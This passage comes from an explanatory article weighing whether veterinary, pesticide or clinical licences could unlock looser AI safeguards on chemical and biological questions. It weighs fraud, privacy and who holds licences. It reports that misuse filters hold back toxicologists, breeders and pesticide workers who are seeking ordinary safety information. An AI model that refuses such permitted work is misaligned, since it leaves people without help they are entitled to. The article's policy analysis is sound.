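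OpenAI already accepts professional licences for one product, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, which is free for verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. They can sign up without an employer's contract. OpenAI does not say that these users get looser safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Vets aren't eligible. Applicants need a National Provider Identifier, which the US government issues only to providers of human health care, so OpenAI would have to accept another identifier before vets could join.

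Proposals to use a pesticide or veterinary licence to loosen an AI company's weapons filter are hard to find, so the idea still rests mostly on analogies with other rules. EPA's *Exemption for Crop Advisors under the Worker Protection Standard* lets licensed crop advisers skip some pesticide safety training if they learned the same material for their licence. In comments to California's pesticide regulator on rodent control, CAPMA asked for licence checks in online sales. Both cases concern physical work or products, and neither shows that a licence would be a good test for access to information.

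### Competent people and unlicensed people

A licensing exam tests competence, not intent, so it would not have settled whether the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases meant harm. Licence holders do risk losing their licence, since a state can revoke it, but this matters only if the AI company reports misuse to the licensing board.

Public registers also make fraud easier because anyone can copy a real vet's name and licence number. The company would have to match the licence to an identity document and protect the account against theft. The company would then hold a record linking a named person to questions about poisons, and Wybitul warns that such records could leak or enable surveillance.

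Licences are also least useful to the people who have the most trouble with the filters. Toxicologists generally need no licence to practise in the United States, though some hold voluntary certificates. The feed toxicologist could be an expert on mould toxins and still have nothing for the company to check, while a farmer with a short-course certificate would qualify. Wheat breeders have the same problem as the toxicologist.

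Many people who handle pesticides have no licence, including the supervised workers for whom EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) requires better safety training. A worker alone in a shed who smells gas may need safety information sooner than the supervisor does. Smallholders in Bangladesh and Ghana may have no certificate that an American company could recognise.

The company shouldn't ask for a licence for most of the fumigator's questions. Manufacturers print instructions on the product, and EPA publishes a guide to recognising and treating pesticide poisoning. Some labels also direct users to a public EPA website for further instructions, according to Penn State Extension's *Using Bulletins Live Two to Meet Endangered Species Act (ESA) Requirements*. A licence check makes more sense for specialised help that goes beyond public guidance but falls well short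 of designing a poison, such as working out why a fumigation failed.
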